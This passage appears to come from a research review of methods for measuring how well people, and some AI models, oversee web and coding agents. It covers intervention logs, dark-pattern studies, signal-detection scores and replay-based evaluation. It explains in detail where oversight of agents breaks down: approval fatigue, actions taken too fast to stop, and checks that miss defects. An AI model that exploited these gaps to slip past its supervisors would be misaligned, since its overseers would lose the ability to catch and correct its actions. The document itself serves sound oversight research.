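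Refusing a request for approval also counts as an intervention, but researchers should record whether the agent asked. A participant who presses "pause" unprompted has to notice the problem alone, without a question like "Shall I enter your Social Security number?" to draw attention to it. If researchers count both kinds of intervention together, a strategy in which the agent asks many questions will seem to make people more observant.

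Researchers also need to know what the participant intended to correct. A participant might stop the agent to change the loan amount and prevent the disclosure by accident. The participant's next step usually shows the reason, because someone worried about disclosing the number will delete it. If it doesn't, researchers can replay the moment once the episode is over and ask why the participant stopped the agent.

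### From a visible problem to a repaired outcome

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the person detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention works only if the person is able to act and a suitable action is available. They offer this as a framework for high-risk AI systems in general and do not measure how often each condition fails. For a web agent, similar reasoning gives a chain of five links:

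| Link | Evidence | How it can break in the loan episode |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is visible | Screen recording, log of what the interface displayed | The agent fills in the field and scrolls past it at once |
| The person sees it | Eye tracking, thinking aloud, interview with a replay | The participant is reading the agent's commentary |
| The person judges it to be a problem | Interview, or a reason given when intervening | The participant thinks the lender requires the number |
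| The person acts before it takes effect | Times of the agent's action, the intervention and the outgoing data | The pause comes after the click on "next" |
| The outcome is put right | Final state of the page or account, the agent's later actions | The agent types the number again after the participant hands back control |

Each type of failure needs a different fix, so a designer can learn little about what to change from the success rate alone. A slower agent would help a participant who reacts too late, but not one who thinks a field is required.

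Seeing and judging are the hardest links to separate. Eye tracking can show that a participant looked at the box, but not that they read the grey word beside it. Approval clicks are even weaker evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep receiving requests stop paying attention to what they approve, and anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Response times help a little, because a very short one can show that the participant didn't read the text. Nobody can read two lines in a fifth of a second. A long delay is ambiguous, because the participant may have been reading carefully or distracted.

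For the fourth link, researchers need to know when the problem became visible, when the participant acted and when the harm took effect. The participant's window for acting runs from the first of these times to the last. If the agent fills in the field and clicks "next" in a single batch, that window may be shorter than a person's reaction time. Researchers should report how many problems gave participants a realistic chance to intervene. Otherwise, readers may blame participants for missing problems when the agent acted too quickly for them to respond.

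Whether a participant can undo a harm depends on what kind it is. A participant who spots a ticked marketing box on the confirmation page can still withdraw consent, but can't take back a Social Security number that the agent has already sent to a lender. A useful scoring scheme therefore separates harms that were stopped in time, reversed afterwards or not put right. Logging should also continue after the participant hands back control, in case the agent repeats the mistake.

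Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, propose a log that would include this last step. They describe each task episode *t* as a trace:

*D*ₜ = ⟨*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *r*ₜ⟩

Here *s*ₜ is the scope of what the person hands over, *o*ₜ is the checking they do afterwards, and *r*ₜ is whether and how they recover control. Chiatti and colleagues argue that the three should be analyzed together, because someone who delegates a lot and steps in promptly may be supervising better than someone who delegates little and checks nothing. They have not yet tested the proposal, and their experiment contains no recoveries because it asked people how they would delegate a similar task in future.

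### CowCorpus: measuring activity

A simpler approach is to log who took each step. Guo and colleagues did this for CowCorpus, the dataset from their study of the CowPilot extension. Each of the 20 participants did ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing on live websites, for a total of 400 runs. The agent used GPT-4o, and the software recorded each action, who took it, the time and a snapshot of the page.

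Guo and colleagues define an intervention event as an unbroken series of steps taken by the person. They calculate four measures for each participant, summing over all of that participant's runs. In the formulas, |τ| is the number of steps in a run τ, and *I*(τ) is the number of intervention events in it.

- **Frequency** is the number of events per step: Σ *I*(τ) / Σ |τ|
- **Intensity** is the number of human steps per agent step: Σ |τ_human| / Σ |τ_agent|
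- **Normalized position** is how far into the run the human steps came, on average: (1/*N*) Σ *t*/|τ|, where *N* is the number of human steps and *t* is the position of each one in its run
- **Handback rate** is the share of events after which the agent acted again: (1/*M*) Σ *b*ₑ, where *M* is the number of events and *b*ₑ is 1 if the agent took at least one later step and 0 if it didn't

Suppose a run has ten steps, and the participant takes steps 6, 7 and 10. That makes two events, so the frequency is 2/10 = 0.2. The intensity is 3/7, or about 0.43. The normalized position is (0.6 + 0.7 + 1.0)/3, or about 0.77. The handback rate is 1/2 because the agent acted again only after the first event.

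People took an average of 1.6 of 8.7 steps on the set tasks and 0.9 of 7.0 on their own tasks. These averages imply about 500 human steps in the whole dataset, but the paper's introduction gives 1,476, so the true total is unclear.

Guo and colleagues used the four measures to sort participants into four styles. "Hands-off" users almost never stepped in. "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and alternated with the agent. "Collaborative" users made short, earlier interventions and reliably gave control back. The clustering method always produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, and with 20 people some of these groups must be very small. Position and handback rate are undefined for someone who never intervenes, because *N* and *M* are zero.

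All four measures describe activity, not success. In the ten-step example, their values would be the same whether the participant used steps 6 and 7 to delete the Social Security number before the form was sent or to change the loan amount while the number went out unnoticed. A high frequency could mean that the participant was alert or that the agent performed poorly. A participant who pauses, checks the page and lets the agent continue has taken no steps, so the pause doesn't count as an event.

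People reported intervening for different reasons. Some corrected mistakes, such as a location filter that the agent chose before finishing a product search. Others added preferences they had not mentioned, like a brand of toothpaste, or helped with dropdown menus and CAPTCHAs. Only the corrections clearly involve a problematic action. A model trained on these events, like the one in PlowPilot, therefore learns when people intervened, which isn't necessarily when they should have.

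The submitted runs are also a selected sample, because participants could try each task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit. They may have preferred runs in which little went wrong. On a second attempt, they would also have known where the agent had failed before, and some stopped it early for that reason. To measure whether interventions succeeded, Guo and colleagues would have needed every attempt and a separate record of the agent's problematic actions.

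### Dark patterns: agents alone

Tang and colleagues did measure outcomes. They built 16 replica sites based on popular shopping, social media and video services, each with one task and one dark pattern. On one site, the task was to buy a pack of paper towels, and an extra item appeared in the cart at checkout. To avoid the pattern, the agent or person had to remove the item before ordering.

Six agents first attempted the tasks without supervision, using fictional personal details. Four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) connected to a browser through the Browser Use software. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were designed to operate computers. Tang and colleagues told all six that they could end a task if they got stuck or didn't want to continue. The researchers then coded whether each agent avoided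 the pattern and whether it recognized the pattern in its written reasoning.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each avoided 10 of the 16 patterns. Operator avoided 11 and stopped to ask the user about the other 5. Agents often avoided patterns without recognizing them, since no agent recognized more than six. GPT-4o avoided a product with emotional advertising because it picked the first item at a reasonable price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed a duplicate item in the cart but went ahead with the order.

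Agents did much worse in other tests. *How Dark Patterns Manipulate Web Agents* used 700 tasks, 100 of them from the real web, and found that dark patterns steered agents to the harmful outcome in over 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. So how much a supervisor can help depends heavily on which agent and dark patterns the researchers choose.

### Dark patterns: people alone and as supervisors

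In the second phase, 22 people each did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight. Tang and colleagues varied the order of tasks and conditions and did not tell participants that the study was about dark patterns. Supervisors watched a recording of Operator at work, with its written plan beside it. Letting the video play counted as approval and skipping the task as disagreement. They could also pause the video, but they could not change what Operator had done.

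The table gives the share of people who avoided each pattern. Each figure is based on 10 to 12 people, so one person changes it by 8 to 10 percentage points.

| Dark pattern | Operator alone | People alone | People supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added steps in a cancellation | avoided | 100% | 100% |
| Advertisement styled as a search result | avoided | 70% | 92% |
| Extra item in the cart | avoided | 70% | 100% |
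| Visual emphasis on the premium plan | avoided | 91% | 100% |
| Pre-ticked advertising consent | asked | 33% | 80% |
| Emotional product description | avoided | 83% | 100% |
| Confusingly worded consent box | asked | 45% | 82% |
| Too many settings to choose from | avoided | 100% | 100% |
| Claims about other buyers | avoided | 100% | 91% |
| Repeated pop-ups | avoided | 83% | 100% |
| Data sharing as a condition of subscribing | asked | 25% | 50% |
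| "Only 2 items left" | avoided | 91% | 100% |
| Forced registration | asked | 40% | 25% |
| Data sharing hidden in the terms | asked | 20% | 33% |
| Countdown timer | avoided | 100% | 100% |
| Shaming message | avoided | 100% | 100% |

Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to fall for dark patterns in 14 of 16 tasks when supervising an agent. But in their figures, avoidance rose for only 10 patterns, stayed at 100% for 4 and fell for 2. Average avoidance across the 16 patterns rose from 72% to 85%, but it's unclear how much of that increase came from the supervisors.

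Operator had already avoided 11 of the patterns by itself in the first phase. If the recordings showed the same behavior, a participant who never intervened would have scored 100% on those videos. Actual supervisors averaged 98%, compared with 90% for people working alone. In two of the failures that Tang and colleagues coded, the participant disagreed with the agent's choice and then misjudged the situation, once because of emotional factors and once because of a product's popularity.

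The other five patterns are more informative because Operator did not resolve them on its own. On these, avoidance averaged 33% for people working alone and 54% for supervisors. But Operator tended to stop and ask, which would have pointed supervisors to the right moment, and participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation. The comparison therefore measures how well people answer an agent's questions more than how well they spot problems unprompted.

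The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. If stopping to ask counts as a failure, Operator alone avoided 69% of the patterns and supervision raised this to 85%. If stopping counts as safe, because nothing harmful has happened yet, Operator alone avoided all 16 patterns and supervision lowered the rate to 85%. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by adding a condition in which somebody approves every request automatically. The supervisor's contribution is the difference between that condition and the supervised one.

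Every supervisor of a given task watched the same recording. This made the comparison between people fair, but it limited the study to 16 agent runs. In another run, Operator might have clicked on the advertisement or picked the product with a countdown timer. Recruiting more people to watch the same 16 videos would not show how supervisors cope with such runs.

It is also hard to credit supervisors with avoiding a dark pattern when they stopped for an unrelated reason. Participants often ended a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and this counted as avoidance even if they never noticed the pattern. For forced registration and both kinds of data sharing, skipping the task was the only way to succeed. Tang and colleagues coded why supervised participants succeeded, and in 17 instances the person had not noticed the pattern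 because of the pace or the limited view. Participants avoided more patterns when supervising than when working alone, but they noticed fewer. When asked whether they had seen any deceptive design, 66% of answers were "no" after supervised tasks, compared with 59% after tasks done alone.

Stopping an agent out of general caution may still protect people, but whether it is a good strategy depends on how often they would also stop an agent that is doing nothing wrong. Measuring that would have required some sites without dark patterns, but all 16 had one.

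### False interventions and signal detection

An intervention is false if the action it was meant to stop was acceptable. False interventions take time and may leave the task unfinished. Success rates don't count them, so a person who stops every action gets a perfect score. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, accounts for both false and missed interventions.

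Suppose two people each supervise 100 agent actions, of which 10 are problematic. Person A stops 8 of the 10 problematic actions and 18 of the 90 acceptable ones. Person B stops 5 problematic actions and 2 acceptable ones.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate *H* (problematic actions stopped) | 8/10 = 0.80 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate *F* (acceptable actions stopped) | 18/90 = 0.20 | 2/90 ≈ 0.022 |
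| Share of interventions that were justified | 8/26 = 31% | 5/7 = 71% |
| Sensitivity *d′* | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Criterion *c* | 0 | 1.0 |

The theory assumes that each action gives the supervisor some amount of evidence that something is wrong. The evidence varies from action to action along a bell curve, and the curve for problematic actions lies further to the right. The supervisor intervenes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations, and the criterion is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint:

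*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is about 0.84. For person A, *d′* is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7. For person B, it is 0 − (−2.01), or about 2.0. A negative *c* means that a person intervenes readily, and a positive *c* means that they need a lot of evidence before intervening.

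Person A has the higher success rate, but B is better at telling problematic actions from acceptable ones. If B lowered their threshold for intervening until they stopped 20% of acceptable actions, as A does, the model predicts that B would stop about 88% of problematic ones. If A became as cautious about intervening as B, A would stop only about 37% of problematic actions.

Which supervisor is better still depends on the task. A prevents three more problems than B but makes 16 more false interventions, so A is preferable if a missed problem is more than about five times as bad as a false intervention. This is probably true of a disclosed Social Security number and false of an unwanted newsletter. According to the model, A's threshold would be the best one for A if a missed problem were nine times as bad as a false intervention, and B's would be the best one for B if it were about 1.2 times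 as bad.

The distinction matters because an interface can change a person's threshold without helping them recognize problems. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual scores for accuracy and for agreement with an AI system do not reveal such shifts. Warning participants that "this agent often makes mistakes" would probably lead them to stop more problems, but also more acceptable actions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models acting as overseers. More detailed records of how a recommendation was reached made the models readier to reject it, which increased false alarms on correct work. People may react differently to longer records.

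To measure false alarms properly, researchers need to include acceptable actions that a suspicious participant might stop. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. In a web study, a comparable action would be a legitimate redirect to an unfamiliar payment company. Researchers should also code changes of preference separately. If the agent picks an acceptable hotel and the participant changes it because they dislike the wallpaper, the change is a false alarm under the model, even though it served the participant well.

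### When the model becomes unreliable

The formulas assume that both bell curves have the same width, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) notes for its own version of the model. They also assume that each person's threshold stays put, which is doubtful once people have learned to expect planted problems. (*Beyond AI advice* calls accepting correct advice a hit and accepting incorrect advice a false alarm. With those definitions *d′* stays the same, but the sign of *c* is reversed, so papers have to be compared with care.)

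Sensitivity also depends on which actions researchers include. Suppose the log in the example also contains 90 harmless scrolls that nobody would think of stopping. Person A's false-alarm rate falls from 18/90 to 18/180, and *d′* rises from 1.7 to 2.1, although A did nothing differently. A strategy that makes the agent scroll more would therefore appear to improve people's judgment. Researchers should define a set of decision points in advance, such as entering personal data or pressing a button that submits something, and count only those.

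The greatest practical difficulty is that there are few problematic actions. With 10, the standard error of *d′* is nearly 0.5 for each person. The difference between A and B is 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.7, so even these 200 observations provide almost no evidence that B is better.

Participants in web studies often face only one or two problems each. Their hit rates are then often 0 or 1, for which *z* is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual repair, which adds half an event to each count:

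*H* = (hits + 0.5) / (problematic actions + 1)

The same correction applies to the false-alarm rate. With two problematic actions, the corrected hit rate can only be 0.17, 0.50 or 0.83, so each additional hit raises *d′* by almost a full point. The correction makes it possible to calculate *d′*, but two actions still provide too little information for a precise estimate.

Pooling everyone's actions gives larger counts, but it mixes people with different thresholds and usually makes *d′* too low. A better option is a mixed-effects model like the one for problematic actions, with *z* in place of the log-odds:

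*z*(probability of intervening) = −*c* + *d′x*

The code *x* is +½ for a problematic action and −½ for an acceptable one. The model can let *c* and *d′* vary by person and task. With one or two problematic actions per person, it can estimate the average sensitivity under a strategy but gives little information about any individual. Reporting hits and false interventions side by side is often enough, and readers can decide for themselves how much each kind of error matters.

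### Silent defects in code

*Looks Fine to Me* studied most of the steps from checking to repair. Each of the 36 programmers supervising its coding agent received two silent defects, which passed the automatic check the programmers had to run, and two visible defects, which made the check fail and display a comment explaining the problem.

The study separates three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully participants thought they had evaluated the agent's work. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly did, such as rereading the requirements, running the code with their own examples or questioning the agent. Effective oversight means finding and fixing the defect.

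One task was to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds, but the automatic check didn't test for that. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the defect, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not have revealed it.

The researchers followed all 71 silent defects with usable results:

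| Stage | Number of defects |
|---|---|
| Participant received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Checked beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, one by reading the code, for a total of 28, or 39%. A researcher who counted only activity would have concluded that people supervised the agent in 92% of cases. The largest drop was between cases where participants checked anything and cases where they checked something relevant. In five cases the participant had the revealing evidence on the screen but didn't recognize it, a failure of judgment rather than attention. Participants' own sense of their oversight was no better a guide, since they were highly confident about most of the defects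 they missed.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round (92% and 91%), but the share of cases in which they recognized the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Practice and feedback seem to have made them better at checking. Success also varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of defects could have led to a very different overall result.

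Neither heart measurements nor eye movements reliably distinguished the defects that participants fixed from those they missed. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of this difference may be the time needed for the repair. They were not typing for 62% of the time when they succeeded, compared with 43% when they missed the defect, which suggests that a log of clicks and keystrokes can miss the moments when people are thinking hardest.

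The visible defects do not provide a comparable success rate, because participants couldn't hand in their work until the check passed, and the comment told them what was wrong. The visible defects may also have affected the next task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the paper treats the result as suggestive. If the effect is real, the spacing of planted problems in a web study could change the success rate as much as the oversight strategy does.

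The paper's results don't include a false-alarm rate, though the tasks with correct code could have been used to calculate one. It is therefore unclear whether participants in the second round got better at telling faulty code from correct code or had also become more willing to change correct code.

### From code to websites

People using web agents probably also check the agent's work without checking the right thing. A page that says "Your booking is confirmed" is the web equivalent of a passed test. Rereading that page is a generic check, while comparing its dates with the original request is a relevant check that would expose a booking for the wrong week. Web researchers can use the same method by listing the checks that would reveal each planted problem, then coding whether participants made at least one of them.

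Time pressure is much greater on the web than it was for the programmers, who could read the code for as long as they liked, run it with invented data and correct it before handing it in. Defects did no harm until then, so the study hardly tested whether people act before a problem takes effect. A person watching a browser may have only seconds to act, and often can't try an action out first. Some repairs are also outside the participant's control. For example, a hotel may refuse to cancel a booking. The 39% success rate should therefore not serve as an estimate for web agents. It could be too high because the programmers had more time, or too low because a wrong date is easier to recognize than a flaw in unfamiliar code.

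## Why success rates cannot be compared when problems occur at different rates

In *Looks Fine to Me*, every programmer received two silent defects, however well they supervised the agent. With web agents, the problems people face usually differ between oversight strategies. Reviewing a plan before the agent starts may lead to fewer problems than approving each action, and to different kinds of problems. The conditional success rate is the share of episodes with a problem in which the person stopped or corrected it, so each strategy's rate is calculated from a different set of episodes.

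The argument against comparing these rates has three premises:

1. A person can catch a problem only in an episode where one arises.
2. The oversight strategy changes which episodes those are.
3. The episodes that drop out differ from those that remain in how likely the person is to catch the problem.

If all three are true, the success rates come from sets of episodes that differ in more than the strategy. Random assignment makes the full groups alike on average, but not the subsets of episodes with a problem, because the strategy affected which episodes had one.

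The third premise applies to participants as well as problems. Careful participants are more likely to remove a risky step from a plan, so careless participants face more of the problems that remain after plan review. Under action approval, both groups face the same number of problems. Plan review could therefore have a lower success rate than action approval even if every problem were equally hard to spot.

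Political scientists have the same problem. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) explain it in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* with an imaginary civics class. The class gets students interested in politics if they were already inclined that way, so those who remain uninterested are the students least likely to vote anyway. If researchers compare them with uninterested students who never took the class, the class may seem to discourage voting. The bias can go in either direction and be any size, and a larger sample doesn't remove it.

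Montgomery and colleagues found this kind of selection or adjustment in 35 of 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals. In nine of them, the article itself showed that the treatment had changed the variable in question. A study of oversight would have the same flaw as those nine if it reported that strategies differ in how often problems occur and then treated the difference in success rates as an effect of the strategies.

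### An example with 100 episodes per strategy

Suppose each episode has at most one problem, and researchers count only problems that arise while the agent is working. Under action approval, 90 of 100 episodes have a problem. Thirty of these problems are easy to catch, such as a newsletter subscription the user never asked for. The other 60 are hard to catch, such as a Social Security number entered in an optional box. People catch 70% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones.

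Plan review removes all the easy problems, because "subscribe to the newsletter" stands out in a written plan, but none of the hard ones, because the step that causes them appears only as "fill in the quote form". People catch the hard problems as often as before.

| | Action approval | Plan review |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems caught | 21 of 30 (70%) | none arise |
| Hard problems caught | 24 of 60 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
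| All problems caught | 45 of 90 (50%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Episodes with completed harm | 45 of 100 (45%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |

The conditional success rate falls by 10 points, although nobody became worse at catching problems. Users also suffer nine fewer harms, which would have come from easy problems that people missed under action approval.

### Grouping episodes by what would have happened

For a fair comparison, researchers would need the success rates under both strategies for the same kinds of episodes. In 2002, the statisticians Frangakis and Rubin proposed a way to define such a set. They group cases by what would happen under each condition, regardless of which condition a case actually receives. They call the groups principal strata, and an oversight study has four:

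- a problem would arise under either strategy
- a problem would arise only under action approval
- a problem would arise only under plan review
- no problem would arise under either strategy

The assigned strategy doesn't change an episode's stratum, so researchers can treat the stratum like a characteristic that existed before the study, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains. This makes comparisons within a stratum fair. Only episodes in which a problem would arise under both strategies have a success or failure to compare under each. Researchers can't tell which episodes these are, because each episode runs under only one strategy.

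In *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, Rubin (2006) shows that ignoring the strata can be misleading. In his invented drug trial, 60% of patients survive with the drug and 40% without it. Survivors have an average quality-of-life score of 700 with the drug and 750 without it, so the drug seems to make life worse for those who live. But among patients who would survive either way, the drug raises the score from 700 to 900. The average for survivors on the drug is low because many of them would have died without it, and those patients score only 600.

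### How far the data can narrow the answer

Researchers who can't identify the strata can still work out the best and worst cases. If plan review never creates a problem, all 60 problems under plan review come from episodes in which a problem would arise either way, and random assignment implies that the action-approval group has about 60 such episodes too.

People in that group caught 45 of 90 problems, but nobody knows how many of the 45 were among those 60. If they caught all of the other 30 problems, they caught 15 of the 60, or 25%. If they caught none of the other 30, they caught 45 of the 60, or 75%. The success rate under plan review is 40%, so the effect of plan review on these episodes is between −35 points (40 − 75) and +15 points (40 − 25).

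With equally large groups, if *n*A and *n*P are the numbers of problems under action approval and plan review, and *s*A is the number caught under action approval, the success rate under action approval for the shared problems lies between

(*s*A − (*n*A − *n*P)) / *n*P and *s*A / *n*P

with any result below 0 or above 1 replaced by that limit. Imai (2008), in *Sharp bounds on the causal effects in randomized experiments with "truncation-by-death"*, proves that such ranges are as narrow as the data allow without further assumptions. The true effect in the example is zero, but these totals would also fit a large loss of ability or a moderate gain.

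The calculation also treats the observed rates as exact, but with 100 independent episodes per strategy, each end of the range has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

### What the range assumes

Random assignment is essential, because without it the action-approval group might contain 40 or 80 of the shared problems instead of about 60. The calculation also requires that episodes not influence one another, for example through carry-over between a participant's episodes. Researchers also have to define problems the same way under both strategies, including how they treat steps deleted from a plan.

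The assumption that plan review never creates a problem is the most doubtful. Researchers can check whether problems are more common under plan review, which would show the assumption is false, but a lower rate wouldn't prove it true. Plans made one of the agents tested by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues less consistent. The assumption can also fail by chance. If every episode had a 90% chance of a problem under action approval and an independent 60% chance under plan review, about 6 in 100 episodes would have a problem only under plan review.

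Without this assumption, the number of episodes with a problem under both strategies could be anywhere from 50 to 60. If it is 50, people might have caught 5 to 45 of those problems under action approval and 14 to 24 under plan review. The effect, measured as the percentage caught under plan review minus the percentage caught under action approval, could then be anywhere from −62 points (28 − 90) to +38 points (48 − 10).

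Researchers could instead assume that people catch the shared problems no more often than those that arise under only one strategy. This is plausible if reviewing a plan mainly removes obvious mistakes. It would be wrong if people learned about subtle risks from the plan, or if obvious mistakes arose mostly from chance events that no plan mentions.

| Does plan review never create a problem? | Are shared problems no easier to catch? | Range for the effect of plan review |
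|---|---|---|
| Assumed | Assumed | −10 to +15 points |
| Assumed | Not assumed | −35 to +15 points |
| Not assumed | Assumed | −22 to +30 points |
| Not assumed | Not assumed | −62 to +38 points |

With both assumptions, the simple comparison of success rates gives the worst case for plan review. But no set of assumptions in the table is enough to show whether plan review helps or hinders people.

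Some statisticians also object to estimating an effect within a principal stratum. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* points out that the stratum is an unknown part of the population, and that its role in decisions is unclear if it is small or empty. A designer can't offer plan review only to users who would meet a problem with or without it, because neither the designer nor the software could identify them.

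### Counting harm in every episode

The simplest remedy is to compare the completed-harm rate, which is the share of all episodes in which a problem arose and nobody stopped or corrected it. This rate has a value for every episode, so random assignment protects the comparison. It combines the other two measures:

completed-harm rate = occurrence rate × (1 − conditional success rate)

In the example, the harm rate is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% for action approval and 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% for plan review. On this evidence, a designer who wants fewer harms should prefer plan review, although its conditional success rate is lower.

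Rubin warns against a similar shortcut in medicine, giving dead patients a quality-of-life score of zero. This makes the comparison possible, but it mixes facts with a judgment about how bad death is. The completed-harm rate depends less on such a judgment, because an episode without a problem contains no completed harm. But it treats a mistake that never happened and one that the user had to catch as equally good, even though catching it took effort.

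The rate is also imprecise in small studies. With 100 episodes per strategy, the nine-point difference has a standard error of about seven points. Researchers would need about 460 episodes per strategy for an 80% chance of detecting it. If problems were ten times rarer, the rates would be 4.5% and 3.6%, and researchers would need about 7,500 episodes per strategy.

A strategy could also reach a completed-harm rate of zero by having people stop everything, so researchers should report completed tasks alongside that rate. Interventions can ruin runs that would have gone well, and there are more of these runs to ruin when agents usually succeed. In *The Intervention Paradox* (2026), interventions lowered agents' performance by up to 26 percentage points on tasks with high success rates, and raised it by 2.8 points on a benchmark where agents often failed. Suppose 10 of 100 runs would fail without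 interventions. If interventions rescue half of those but spoil 10% of the rest, they rescue 5 runs and spoil 9, so fewer runs succeed overall.

*Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) compares several remedies for this bias on real data. In the original experiment, election officials received emails asking how to vote, signed with either a Latino or a non-Latino white name. They answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers also wanted to know whether replies to Latino names were less friendly, but they could measure friendliness only when officials replied.

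| Comparison | Difference in friendliness for Latino names |
|---|---|
| Replies that officials sent | −3.5 points |
| All emails, counting no reply as unfriendly | −6.1 points |
| Matched pairs in which both officials replied | −5.6 points |
| Range for officials who would reply to either name | −66 to +65 points |

The difference was statistically significant across all emails but not among sent replies. Counting every email is like using the completed-harm rate, and it addresses a slightly different question from the original one. The matched pairs rely on the assumption that both officials would also have replied if the names had been swapped, which nobody can verify. The range requires much weaker assumptions, but here it excludes almost no possible values.

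### Giving everyone the same problem

To measure how well people catch problems, researchers can give every participant the same mistake at the same point, whichever strategy they use. In the example, if everyone faced the 60 hard problems, the success rate would be 40% under both strategies, and researchers would correctly conclude that plan review did not affect how often people caught them.

Plan review makes it difficult to give every participant the same problem. If a participant deletes "subscribe to the newsletter" from the plan and the agent subscribes anyway, the episode tests how people react to a disobedient agent. Researchers could use only mistakes that a normal plan wouldn't mention, such as filling in an optional box. They would probably have to script the mistake, since the agent may not make it every time.

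This design leaves out any benefit from preventing problems, which may be the main benefit of plan review. The overall success rate also depends on the mix of problems researchers choose. In the example, people catch 50% of the problems when 30 are easy and 60 are hard, but they would catch 55% if there were equal numbers of each. Researchers should report the success rate for each type separately.

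Giving every participant the same problems can also hide a real effect on attention. In the example, participants using action approval would normally meet 30 easy problems that plan review removes, and those might keep them alert for the hard ones. Equal exposure removes that difference, so the results may not reflect how people perform in normal use.

A less artificial option is to compare success only on tasks where a problem arises in every episode under both strategies. Coppock describes the equivalent check for email experiments, where the reply rate has to be 100% in both groups. This comparison can still mislead when a task has only a few episodes, because a problem that has a 90% chance of arising in each episode will appear in all of six episodes about half the time. Researchers should choose the tasks from earlier trial runs, since choosing them from the study's own results would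 bring back the selection problem.

Separating easy from hard problems within ordinary episodes can help too, as long as researchers label them without looking at the outcomes. If a coder calls a problem hard because people missed it, the comparison becomes circular. Rubin recommends using information from before the experiment that predicts both whether a case will drop out and how it will turn out. In a web study, this could include the task and the participant's score on a short vigilance test. Using this information makes the groups more alike, but a vigilance test won't capture everything that makes one person remove a risky step and another keep it.

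### Replaying a run with and without the intervention

In a resettable environment, researchers can test an intervention directly. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. AI models acted as supervisors, following recorded runs step by step and seeing each irreversible action before it happened. They could replace one action per run, without knowing whether the run would fail.

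To score an intervention, the software restored the exact state before the replaced action, carried out the supervisor's choice and let the same agent finish the task alone, five times. It then did the same with the agent's original action. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the intervention.

The replay with the original action serves as a control. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this control, a study would credit the supervisor with recoveries that needed no help.

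All five supervisors saw the same 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

| Supervisor | Interventions in failing runs | Gain in success on failing runs | Interventions in succeeding runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
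| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

Counting interventions would have given every supervisor a score of at least 95%, but the replays show much smaller and more varied benefits. GPT-6.1 Sol often made the agent read another document early in the run, after which the agent could repeat its mistake. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw the complete runs and knew that they had failed, its corrections raised success by 45.2 points. Researchers should therefore be wary of judging live supervision by how well someone explains a mistake afterwards.

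Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent rarely avoided when restarted at its first irreversible action, so the gains apply only to failures of that kind. The agents were small models, and 41 of the 62 failures came from one of them. Most of the successful runs came from a stronger agent, so the supervisors might have guessed the outcome from its style. Extra tests with successful runs by the weaker agents showed no sign that they did.

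The method could work with people on a replica site. Researchers could record a participant's veto, restore the site to its state just before the veto, and let the agent continue alone, once with the veto and once without it. This would measure the effect of one intervention rather than of having a supervisor throughout, because a participant who missed the first chance to intervene might have stepped in later. To include later interventions, researchers would need new participants for the continuations, since the original one already knows what happens.

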